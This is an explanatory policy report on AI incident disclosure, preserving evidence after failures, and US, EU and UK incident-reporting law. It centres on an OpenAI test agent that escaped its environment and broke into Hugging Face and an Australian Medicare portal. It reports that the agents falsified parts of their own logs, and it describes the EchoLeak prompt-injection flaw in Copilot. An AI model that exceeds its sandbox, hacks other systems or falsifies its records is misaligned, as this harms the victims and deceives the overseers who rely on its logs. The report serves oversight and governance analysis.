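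OpenAI is probably less worried about the fines than about California's other demands. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, although other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. California also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. Those demands could cost far more, and they give OpenAI a stronger reason to be careful about what it hands over.

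The argument that OpenAI concealed incidents is stronger where it was slow to warn the people affected. In June an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. Koch and his co-authors quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of the company's delayed disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked". They also say OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when asked.

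How much of the Australian delay was due to a lack of candor depends on when OpenAI found the breach. If it discovered the June activity only in September, it mainly failed at monitoring, but if it knew in July, it left another government unaware for two months. The practical harm is similar in both cases because the victim can lose evidence too. An organization that keeps its logs for 30 days would have had none left from June by the time it learned of the breach.

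### Three researchers lose their jobs

At the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three disputed this and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

The details come mainly from Koch and his co-authors, who are openly critical of OpenAI. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive email, which she could still see because of a company error, and had reported it within minutes.

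Whether OpenAI retaliated against them depends on what they shared and whether they had permission. The company had published no supporting evidence by mid-October. A just culture would let a company dismiss someone who deliberately leaked its secrets, but it would probably protect Wang if her account is accurate and complete. Firing someone for doing what she describes would teach colleagues to close the email and say nothing.

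Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firing, other employees cannot see them. They know that the company fired a colleague who had worked with outside investigators, so they may give the next investigators shorter answers than METR got in August. Nobody has measured such an effect, and some employees have become more outspoken. One announced his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, writing that he had "decided that the current path is unacceptable".

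Government demands could also make employees cautious about putting concerns in writing. In its August 20 subpoena, Alabama asks OpenAI to name everyone who has raised a safety concern about any model test, with no date limit, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state may only want witnesses, and some employees would probably be glad to testify. But an engineer with a small doubt about a test now has to consider that writing it down could put her name on a list for state lawyers. She might mention it only in conversation, which would leave investigators no record of it.

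### Why the order of events proves little

OpenAI kept publishing cases after California's subpoena, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that legal threats silence companies. California's complaint also revealed the figure of 80 losses of control, which OpenAI had given the attorney general's office but had not published. That is the clearest example in this case of legal action making a fact public. However, other developers can't use a total alone to find faults in their own systems.

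It is much harder to say whether legal action made OpenAI more or less candid overall. Researchers would need to know what it would have disclosed without the threat of legal action, and there was no period free of that threat to compare with. In June, before the attack, 42 states had subpoenaed OpenAI over matters such as advertising and its treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Florida had sued it the same month. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding more transparency about the attack after it happened. OpenAI's lawyers were therefore probably thinking about litigation when the company made its first admission in July.

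OpenAI was also under pressure from Hugging Face, which was publishing its own findings, and from outside investigators, who exposed at least one other incident, at a German-language wiki. Members of Congress added to the pressure by introducing two AI safety bills two days after OpenAI's admission. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to disclose bad news early and to limit how much it disclosed. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, gave a more favorable explanation for the September framework, saying that the industry had no formal standard for disclosure and that OpenAI wanted to help set one.

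Counting OpenAI's disclosures has the same weakness as counting hospital reports. The company was searching months of old records with better monitoring software, so it would have had more to publish in October than in July even if its willingness to publish had stayed the same.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, warned that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems because they feared "punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns", according to Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. OpenAI's conduct is poor evidence of whether companies hide problems, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack. An incident that only the company could see would be a better test, but the public would not know about it if the company stayed silent. His colleague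 Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies need both an incentive to disclose defects and a credible penalty if they don't.

The most useful missing evidence is the date OpenAI discovered each incident. With those dates, a researcher could measure how long the company took to disclose comparable incidents before and after September 30. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. Longer delays after the subpoena would suggest that lawyers had slowed disclosure, although the September framework and the second pause would still complicate the comparison. California may obtain these dates during the lawsuit.

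A comparison with another company would also help, and European investigations may make one possible. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

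Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market. Such an order would be the first halt in this case that OpenAI did not choose. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers these tests.

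Other developers may conclude that disclosure attracts investigators, since the Commission is looking at two companies that disclosed. But California has sued only OpenAI over the attack. If the Commission establishes when each company found its incidents and told the victims, researchers could check whether, after the subpoena, OpenAI became slower than Anthropic to notify them. They would have to allow for differences in how many incidents each company had and how hard it looked for them.

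## Stopping a system without losing the evidence

OpenAI kept the weights of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but without the old test environment, an investigator could not easily recreate the situation where the model went wrong. Companies can avoid this kind of loss by copying the relevant evidence before repairs begin, but the law so far requires little of this.

### What a rerun requires

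Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled a task. They also identify the records an investigator would need to tell these causes apart. The table follows their list and adds a row for human decisions, which mattered at both Uber and Cruise.

| Evidence | What it can settle | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
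| Weights and exact model version | Whether the same input leads to the same failure again | The company replaces or deletes the model |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and settings | Whether the instructions or random variation contributed | Someone edits the file |
| User prompts, web pages and emails the agent read | What the agent was responding to | Logs expire and web pages change |
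| Tool calls, their results and the tool versions | What the agent did and what came back | An outside service deletes its own logs |
| Permissions and credentials | What the agent was able to reach | Security staff revoke them, usually for good reason |
| Surrounding software, such as filters | Whether the fault lay outside the model | Engineers patch it |
| Human interventions | Who approved, overrode or stopped an action | Nobody writes them down |

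A missing piece of evidence can make the rest misleading. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. An investigator who had Grok's weights but only the old prompt might have run the model for days without seeing this behavior.

Another of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, but the public advisories left out the details needed to explain why Copilot obeyed. It may have misclassified the hidden commands as the user's request, or it may have identified them as coming from outside and followed them anyway. These faults would need different repairs. An outsider would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's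 written reasoning to tell which one occurred, and even that reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

Some investigations don't require rerunning the system. The NTSB explained the Tempe crash from data and interviews, without running Uber's software itself. But Uber's engineers had written the one-second braking delay into the program, where a person could find it. Nobody wrote an instruction telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. When a model has learned a behavior, its weights may be the only place to look for the cause.

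A log also records only one run. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can do different things with the same prompt. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that agent failures are often "behavioral and non-deterministic", with no patch to issue. If an agent misuses a password in 2 percent of runs, an engineer who changes the model and repeats the task once will probably see it behave well even if the change did nothing. She would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault if it still occurred at that rate. She would also need to run the old model to find out that the original rate was 2 percent.

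Investigators must also be able to trust the log, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs. A new standard called TRACE may help with part of this problem. It uses security features in the computer's hardware to produce a tamper-resistant record of the software, policies and tools an agent ran with (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). This record could prove which version ran, but it would not include a copy of that version, so a company could still delete the model and keep only the record.

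Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would expose the private conversations of people uninvolved in any incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They would keep logs longer from the start if an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts. Anthropic's discovery in October 2026 of months-old misbehavior by its agents supports keeping logs longer from the start, because a company can't respond to an incident by extending the period before it knows that something went wrong.

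### Europe's bar on altering the system

The clearest legal rule against tampering is in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents and then investigate them without delay. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" until it has informed the authorities.

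This rule is weaker than a freeze because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for permission, so it could notify them and change the system on the same day. The rule applies to investigations that alter the system, and it is unclear whether it also covers an urgent repair that nobody calls an investigation. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, and the wording does not seem to bar changes made before the report. The European Commission's *Article 73* lets a provider shorten that gap by sending an incomplete first report and finishing it later. Nothing in the article requires the provider to copy the version that failed.

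The AI Act also requires providers and the organizations that use their systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to notice most accidents but not to finish investigating them. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, so a company that kept its logs for only the European minimum would have deleted them 14 months before the report came out.

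Few companies have to follow these rules yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including the one on logs. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

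Sources disagree about when the duty to report incidents begins. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, while Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The central bank's dates are the better guide to when a company will have to comply, because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been delayed. The August date can also be defended, because the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

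Two exceptions will remain after the delay ends. The amended law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 73 already did not apply directly to road vehicles, and the amended law extends that exception to machinery. The European ban on tampering will therefore not directly protect the evidence after a robotaxi crash, and probably not after a delivery robot accident, unless lawmakers add a similar rule to the laws on those products.

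The amendment gives the authorities a stronger power over some other systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as an AI company's own chatbot. It can order a company to explain how its system works and to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. It can also question staff during an inspection, which could preserve some of their tacit knowledge. A company that disobeys faces a fine. But the office has to know about an incident before it can issue a useful order, and "data and documents" is a vague description of a set of weights and the software needed to run them.

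The most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting scheme. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks until the incident is over, a final report within 60 days after that, and a duty to keep the documentation for at least five years. Five years would outlast most investigations, but a company could keep every document about a model and still delete the model itself.

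American companies have a more general duty to keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a court can penalize them for destroying it. This works fairly well after an injury but does little to preserve evidence from near misses, because nobody expects to be sued over them.

### An exchange without a safe harbor

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, published a draft proposal to fill part of this gap voluntarily. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance and reusable tests.

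Members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also have to report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation.

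| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

OpenAI would have met some of these deadlines after the Hugging Face attack. If the deadlines had run from July 20, when the two companies compared evidence, OpenAI's admission a day later would have fallen within the four business days. Its technical report came out 37 days after July 20, although it could have argued that its first statement counted as a preliminary report. Its late warning to Australia about the Medicare portal is harder to judge without knowing when OpenAI found the breach.

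SAFE's members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. These records would cover much of what an investigator needs to read about an incident. Axios's list does not include the model's weights or a copy of the surrounding software, so keeping everything on it would not ensure that anyone could rerun an incident. SAFE would probably lose some members if it added them, since many companies rent their model and have no weights to keep.

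Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows the example of NASA's confidential reporting program for aviation, and he compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. This combines two systems that aviation keeps separate. NASA collects voluntary reports from people and removes their identities. Accident investigators recover flight recorders whether or not the airline agrees, but SAFE would ask companies to volunteer the equivalent records from their agents.

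It would also offer them no safe harbor. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that an injured party's lawyers could demand the records a company had preserved for SAFE. That is fair to the injured party, but it gives a cautious company a reason to log less. An Nvidia executive, Julien Soriano, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, though that may change once they have something damaging to report.

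SAFE's success also depends on who joins. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused the incidents that prompted the draft, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that neither company was a member of the alliance when it published the draft. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, with the draft open to anyone on the code-sharing site GitHub.

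Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He may be right, but someone still has to work out what each report means. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its early stages.

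### Orders to destroy a model

Some regulators require deletion instead of preservation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models and the data used to build them.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos, the face data it had extracted without consent, and the models it had developed with users' photos. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow and accuse innocent customers. A 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models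 derived from them.

There are good reasons for such orders. If a company is allowed to keep a model built from data it had no right to use, it still profits from breaking the law. People can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. Deleting their photos alone may not protect them, because a model can memorize part of its training data and later reproduce it, a problem that Ezell and colleagues also describe. Any extra copy could also be stolen, and people who never agreed to the first copy have not agreed to an archive either.

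The Rite Aid case shows how deletion can limit later investigation. False matches that led to accusations were incidents in the sense used here, and the company had collected images of the people they hurt. One of those customers might want her picture deleted, while another might want an expert to test the system and show that it was much worse at recognizing people like her. After deletion, the expert could read about the system's errors but could not test a new explanation for them.

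Both orders came at the end of an investigation, so the FTC had already gathered evidence for its own case. Neither created a sealed archive for other investigators. FTC deletion orders often contain an exception for material that a government agency requests or that the law requires a company to keep. Another investigator or a court can use such an exception to save evidence, but only if they ask before the deletion deadline. A customer who doesn't yet know that a false match caused her trouble can't ask in time.

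A regulator could reduce this conflict by treating the photos and the model separately. To test a face-recognition model for false matches, an investigator needs the model and a set of test faces, which can come from volunteers. The investigator usually needs the original photos only if they may have caused the fault. The regulator could therefore order the company to stop using the model and immediately delete most of the photos, while a sealed copy of the model is kept for a fixed period. The case for deleting the model immediately is much stronger if nobody has an open claim or a serious unanswered question about it.

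### Sealed copies with a custodian

A company under investigation is a poor choice to hold the only copy of the evidence, because it may alter the copy, lose it in a repair or go out of business. After the Cruise crash, the police let the company take the car away and download the data itself.

The cheapest safeguard is a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A company can send a regulator the hash of its weights within minutes without revealing anything about them. If the company later produces weights with the same hash, the regulator knows they are the same ones. But a hash can't restore a deleted file.

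To guard against deletion, someone other than the company has to hold a copy. This *custodian* could be a court-appointed expert, a government laboratory or a commercial firm that already stores software for parties who don't trust each other. The custodian would receive an encrypted copy, and the company and the regulator would each hold part of the key, so neither could open it alone. A thief who broke into the custodian's computers couldn't read the copy either.

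AI companies would have reasonable objections to an outside copy. The weights of a leading model are among the most valuable things they own, and the model that attacked Hugging Face would be dangerous in the wrong hands. For such a model, it may be safer to leave the encrypted weights on the company's computers, keep part of the key elsewhere, and accept some risk that the company destroys the weights. A robot's driving software is much less dangerous, so the argument for an outside copy is stronger.

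A sealed copy is also useless unless someone can test it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work on the company's premises or through a special connection to the model, with technical help. They cite the British and American AI safety institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release, but o1 was a working model that its developer wanted to release. An investigator who opens a three-year-old archive from a closed program would have no developer to call, so the custodian should check at the start that the copy runs.

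### Limits short of a full stop

A regulator can preserve more knowledge by stopping only the dangerous part of a service, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The state's 2026 rules also let it limit speed, fleet size and driving in bad weather.

Whether a limit protects anyone depends on the fault. Waymo's cars were driving into freeway construction zones, so keeping them off freeways removed the danger. Restricting where Cruise's cars drove would not have worked in 2023, because they could have dragged someone on any street. A safety driver could have stopped the car, and California still let Cruise test with safety drivers after suspending its driverless permits.

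Lower speeds make almost any collision less severe. When Uber resumed testing in 2018, it cut its cars' top speed from 45 miles per hour to 25. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has about 69 percent less at 25 than at 45.

Capping the size of a fleet reduces the number of injuries, but it doesn't make each car safer and it slows learning. Suppose a fault injures someone once every 2 million miles, and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars would injure someone about every 20 days, and a fleet of 100 about every 200 days. To be 95 percent confident that a repair had lowered the injury rate, the company would need about 6 million miles without an injury. That would take the large fleet 60 days and the small one 600. Simulation and closed tracks can shorten the wait if they reproduce the fault realistically.

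Operators could limit an AI agent in a similar way by removing its internet access, restricting its tools or requiring a person to approve each purchase or message. The agent could then keep doing harmless work while engineers study what it did wrong.

Software updates to a fleet that is still operating may overwrite the version that failed, so a regulator who imposes a partial restriction should require the company to archive that version before installing another. In California, this is most needed after a near miss, because the state's rule on preserving sensor data does not cover near misses.

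### A delivery robot ordered off the street

Suppose a delivery robot turns sharply on a sidewalk and knocks over a woman, breaking her hip. The city orders the operator's 40 robots off the street that evening. The order could preserve the evidence as follows.

| What is frozen | Who holds it | Who may test it | When it may be deleted or released |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot and its storage drive | The investigator | The investigator, with the company and the woman's expert present for any test that could damage it | After the final report and the end of any legal claim |
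| Weights, control software, maps and settings | The custodian, with a working copy at the company | The investigator, the company and, under a confidentiality agreement, the woman's expert, each on a copy | The same |
| Video and sensor data from ten minutes before to ten minutes after | The custodian, with a copy for the investigator | The same people, using copies with bystanders' faces blurred where possible | The same |
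| The remote operator's commands, screen recording and messages | The investigator | The investigator | The same |
| That day's video from the other 39 robots | The company | The investigator, on request | After 90 days, unless the investigator asks for it |
| Training data | The company, which may not change it | The investigator, on the company's premises | When the investigator rules it out as a cause, if no claim depends on it |

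The first hour matters most. The robot must not drive itself back to the depot, where it might upload its data, download an update and wipe its memory. A technician should block updates and copy whatever is in temporary memory before switching the robot off, because switching it off erases that data. By the next morning, the company should have suspended automatic deletion on its servers and sent hashes of the software and model weights to the city.

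Within the first week, the investigator should interview the remote operator and the engineers who worked on steering. The company should keep them on the payroll until they have been interviewed, which Cruise failed to do with some of its witnesses.

The company can still repair the fault. Its engineers can work on a copy of the software, give the repaired version a new number and test it on a closed course. They can run the old and new versions through the same turn several hundred times and compare how often each goes wrong. The city could then let ten robots return to one neighborhood at walking speed, each with an employee beside it, and lift the limits as the results come in.

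The deletion rule should include a date as well as a condition, because otherwise the archive might be kept forever simply because nobody reviews it. In California, an injured adult usually has two years to sue, so the city could review the archive when that period ends and once a year afterwards. Anyone who wants to keep it longer would have to give a reason. The limit on the other robots' video is shorter, at 90 days, because that video mostly shows passersby. If one of those robots made the same sharp turn that day without hitting anyone, the investigator would want the video, so she should search for similar turns before the 90 days run out.

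In Europe, the city's own order would probably have to ban altering the robot, since Article 73 does not directly cover machinery. Wherever it is, the city would also have to decide who pays. A small robot company might not survive a long halt, and a custodian will not store files for a bankrupt customer indefinitely. The city could require a storage deposit when it first issues the permit, while the company still has money and wants to operate.

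## Legal protection for companies and employees who report

Investigators can test a sealed copy of a robot's software, but they still need the company's engineers and managers to explain it. How freely those people talk depends partly on what a regulator, a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer may do with their answers. American aviation law settled many of these questions decades ago. The new state AI laws mostly require companies to report and give them little protection. A federal bill would protect them so broadly that a guilty company could escape the consequences by reporting an incident.

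### What aviation law protects

American pilots who break a rule by mistake can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and holds the reports. Each form has a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts call the pilot if they have questions, then stamp the strip and send it back. They also remove other identifying details, so NASA couldn't name the pilot later even if the FAA asked.

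The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that they reported. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar data, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension. To qualify, the pilot must have reported within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and violations that show a pilot is unfit to fly don't qualify. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names included.

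The FAA's rules therefore keep the report from the agency and also spare the pilot a penalty when other evidence proves the violation. The second protection is generous, which helps explain the strict conditions.

A separate arrangement for airlines is a closer model for AI companies. An airline can avoid a fine by disclosing its own violation before the FAA learns of it, provided the violation was inadvertent, the airline stopped it immediately, and the FAA accepts its plan for a lasting fix. This gives airlines a reason to report early and fix the problem.

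Federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash in a lawsuit for damages over that crash. The board's regulations apply this ban only to the board's own report, which contains its analysis and the probable cause. Litigants can still use investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed but not about their opinion of the cause.

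If Elaine Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial after the Tempe crash, their lawyers could not have shown the jury the NTSB's finding of an "inadequate safety culture". But they could have offered the factual report on the car's software and hired an expert to draw the same conclusion from it.

The bar on using the NTSB's report in court covers only suits for damages, so it does little to reassure a pilot who fears prosecution. It also does more to keep the NTSB out of lawsuits than to protect the people it interviews, because interview records count as facts, which it doesn't cover, and often end up in the public file. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The NTSB may not publish the audio, and a court can let litigants hear it only if they need it for a fair trial.

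### Britain's no-blame inspectors and prison sentences

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines no-blame investigations with severe penalties for concealment. Government-appointed inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents involving self-driving vehicles. They can demand evidence but have no role in deciding who is to blame. Companies must also give the authorities safety information. A company commits a crime if it withholds required information or gives false or misleading information, and managers who go along with this can be personally liable. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the crime is connected to a later death or serious injury.

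This comes close to a just culture for companies. A company whose car made an unforeseen mistake would face an inquiry and perhaps restrictions on its cars, but one that hid the mistake could face prosecution. Under such a law, the Cruise managers who chose to play a video and wait for questions would have had a strong personal reason to mention the dragging. The threat of prosecution could also make managers send every answer through a lawyer, which would slow an investigation.

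It is too early to know which effect is stronger. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the inspectors and criminal offenses will not cover fully authorized cars until then at the earliest.

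### What American AI companies must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

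Congress has two proposals for AI incident reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes the other, which would create a reporting program inside the Defense Department. A House subcommittee included that program in a May draft of the annual defense bill.

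| Law or proposal | What it covers | Who receives the report, and when | Penalty for silence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or mass damage | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
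| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | The same as New York | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models that try to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Secretary of Commerce, within 7 days | Up to $2 million for each day | House bill |
| Defense Department program | AI that causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or leaves its approved limits | An official chosen by the Secretary of Defense | Unclear, as is who must report | Draft for the 2027 defense bill |

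Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun, and the final version may leave the program out. Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, will expire.

The state laws cover fewer models than their titles suggest because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. California and Illinois encourage companies to report incidents with models below the threshold but don't require it.

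Both states can also fine only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's database copy of SB 53, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a smaller developer of a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

The state fines are small for a large company. If an honest report would cost a company more than $1 million in legal trouble and lost business, California's fine alone would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the company's failure to report were certain to be discovered. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The federal bill would allow much larger fines, up to $180 million for a company that missed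 the deadline by 90 days.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when a company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is unsure whether an event qualifies could argue that the 15 days haven't started. Illinois's 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires a warning to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also requires a warning within 24 hours in these cases.

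Investigators may learn little even from a report filed on time. California and Illinois ask for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Under the federal bill, a company would report known or suspected causes, including failed safeguards, and send updates as it learns more. It would also report when it discovered the problem, a date that outsiders still don't know for many of OpenAI's incidents.

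### Whether the laws covered the Hugging Face attack

Arnold and Llerena doubt that any of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack. Only California's was in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or death, and nobody was physically hurt.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe under the laws, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

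Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July, before the detailed investigations came out. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. They found it easier to argue that the test was not designed to produce this behavior, because it was meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to establish, since a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage.

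The case that a report was required grew stronger in August, when METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. This falsification looks more like deception than anything known in July. It helps less in deciding whether the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could still dispute.

The larger problem is that a company has to answer these questions before it knows whether to report, and answering them may require the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or reveal a security failure. They would let an agency adjust the list as people learn which events matter. They also suggest that a company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later.

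The federal bill is closer to this approach. If it had been in force in spring 2026 and had covered OpenAI's models, the first report would have been due by early June, because OpenAI's staff noticed the first unauthorized internet use in late May. That was about five weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. A report on what responders found on July 5 would have been due by July 12, a day after the break-in, although the bill calls for faster reports when there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

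OpenAI might have claimed an exemption for behavior that appears only in a test designed to provoke it. A report in June would have prevented the attack only if someone at the Commerce Department had understood it and acted.

The bill also defines near misses narrowly. A company must report a serious incident that was reasonably likely to happen but was avoided by luck, for example because the user lacked the skill to cause harm. This provision doesn't apply if the company's own safeguards stopped the incident. Companies therefore wouldn't have to report every blocked request, but regulators would learn less about which safeguards work.

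### What the authorities may do with a report

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests. New York rewrote its act to align with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so its reports probably get similar treatment. But keeping reports from the public is a weak protection, because neither California nor Illinois stops the attorney general from using a company's report to build a case against it, or an injured person's lawyers from demanding a copy.

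The federal bill borrows a stronger model from cybersecurity. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, requires companies that run services such as power and water to report serious cyberattacks to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. Litigants can't demand the report in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. Regulators generally can't punish a company based on what it reported.

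If a company stays silent, the agency can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena. Information handed over under a subpoena doesn't have the same protection as a report, and the agency can pass it to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a reason to report before they are subpoenaed. There has been little time to see whether this works, because the duty to report depends on a detailed rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one.

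| Source of the protection | Can the public get the report? | Can the government use it against the company? | Can people who sue use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois | No | Yes | The laws don't prevent it |
| 2022 cyber law | No | Generally not | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Only to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger | No |

The bill makes an exception that lets agencies use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. It therefore seems to allow a precautionary halt based on a company's own report, but not a punitive one.

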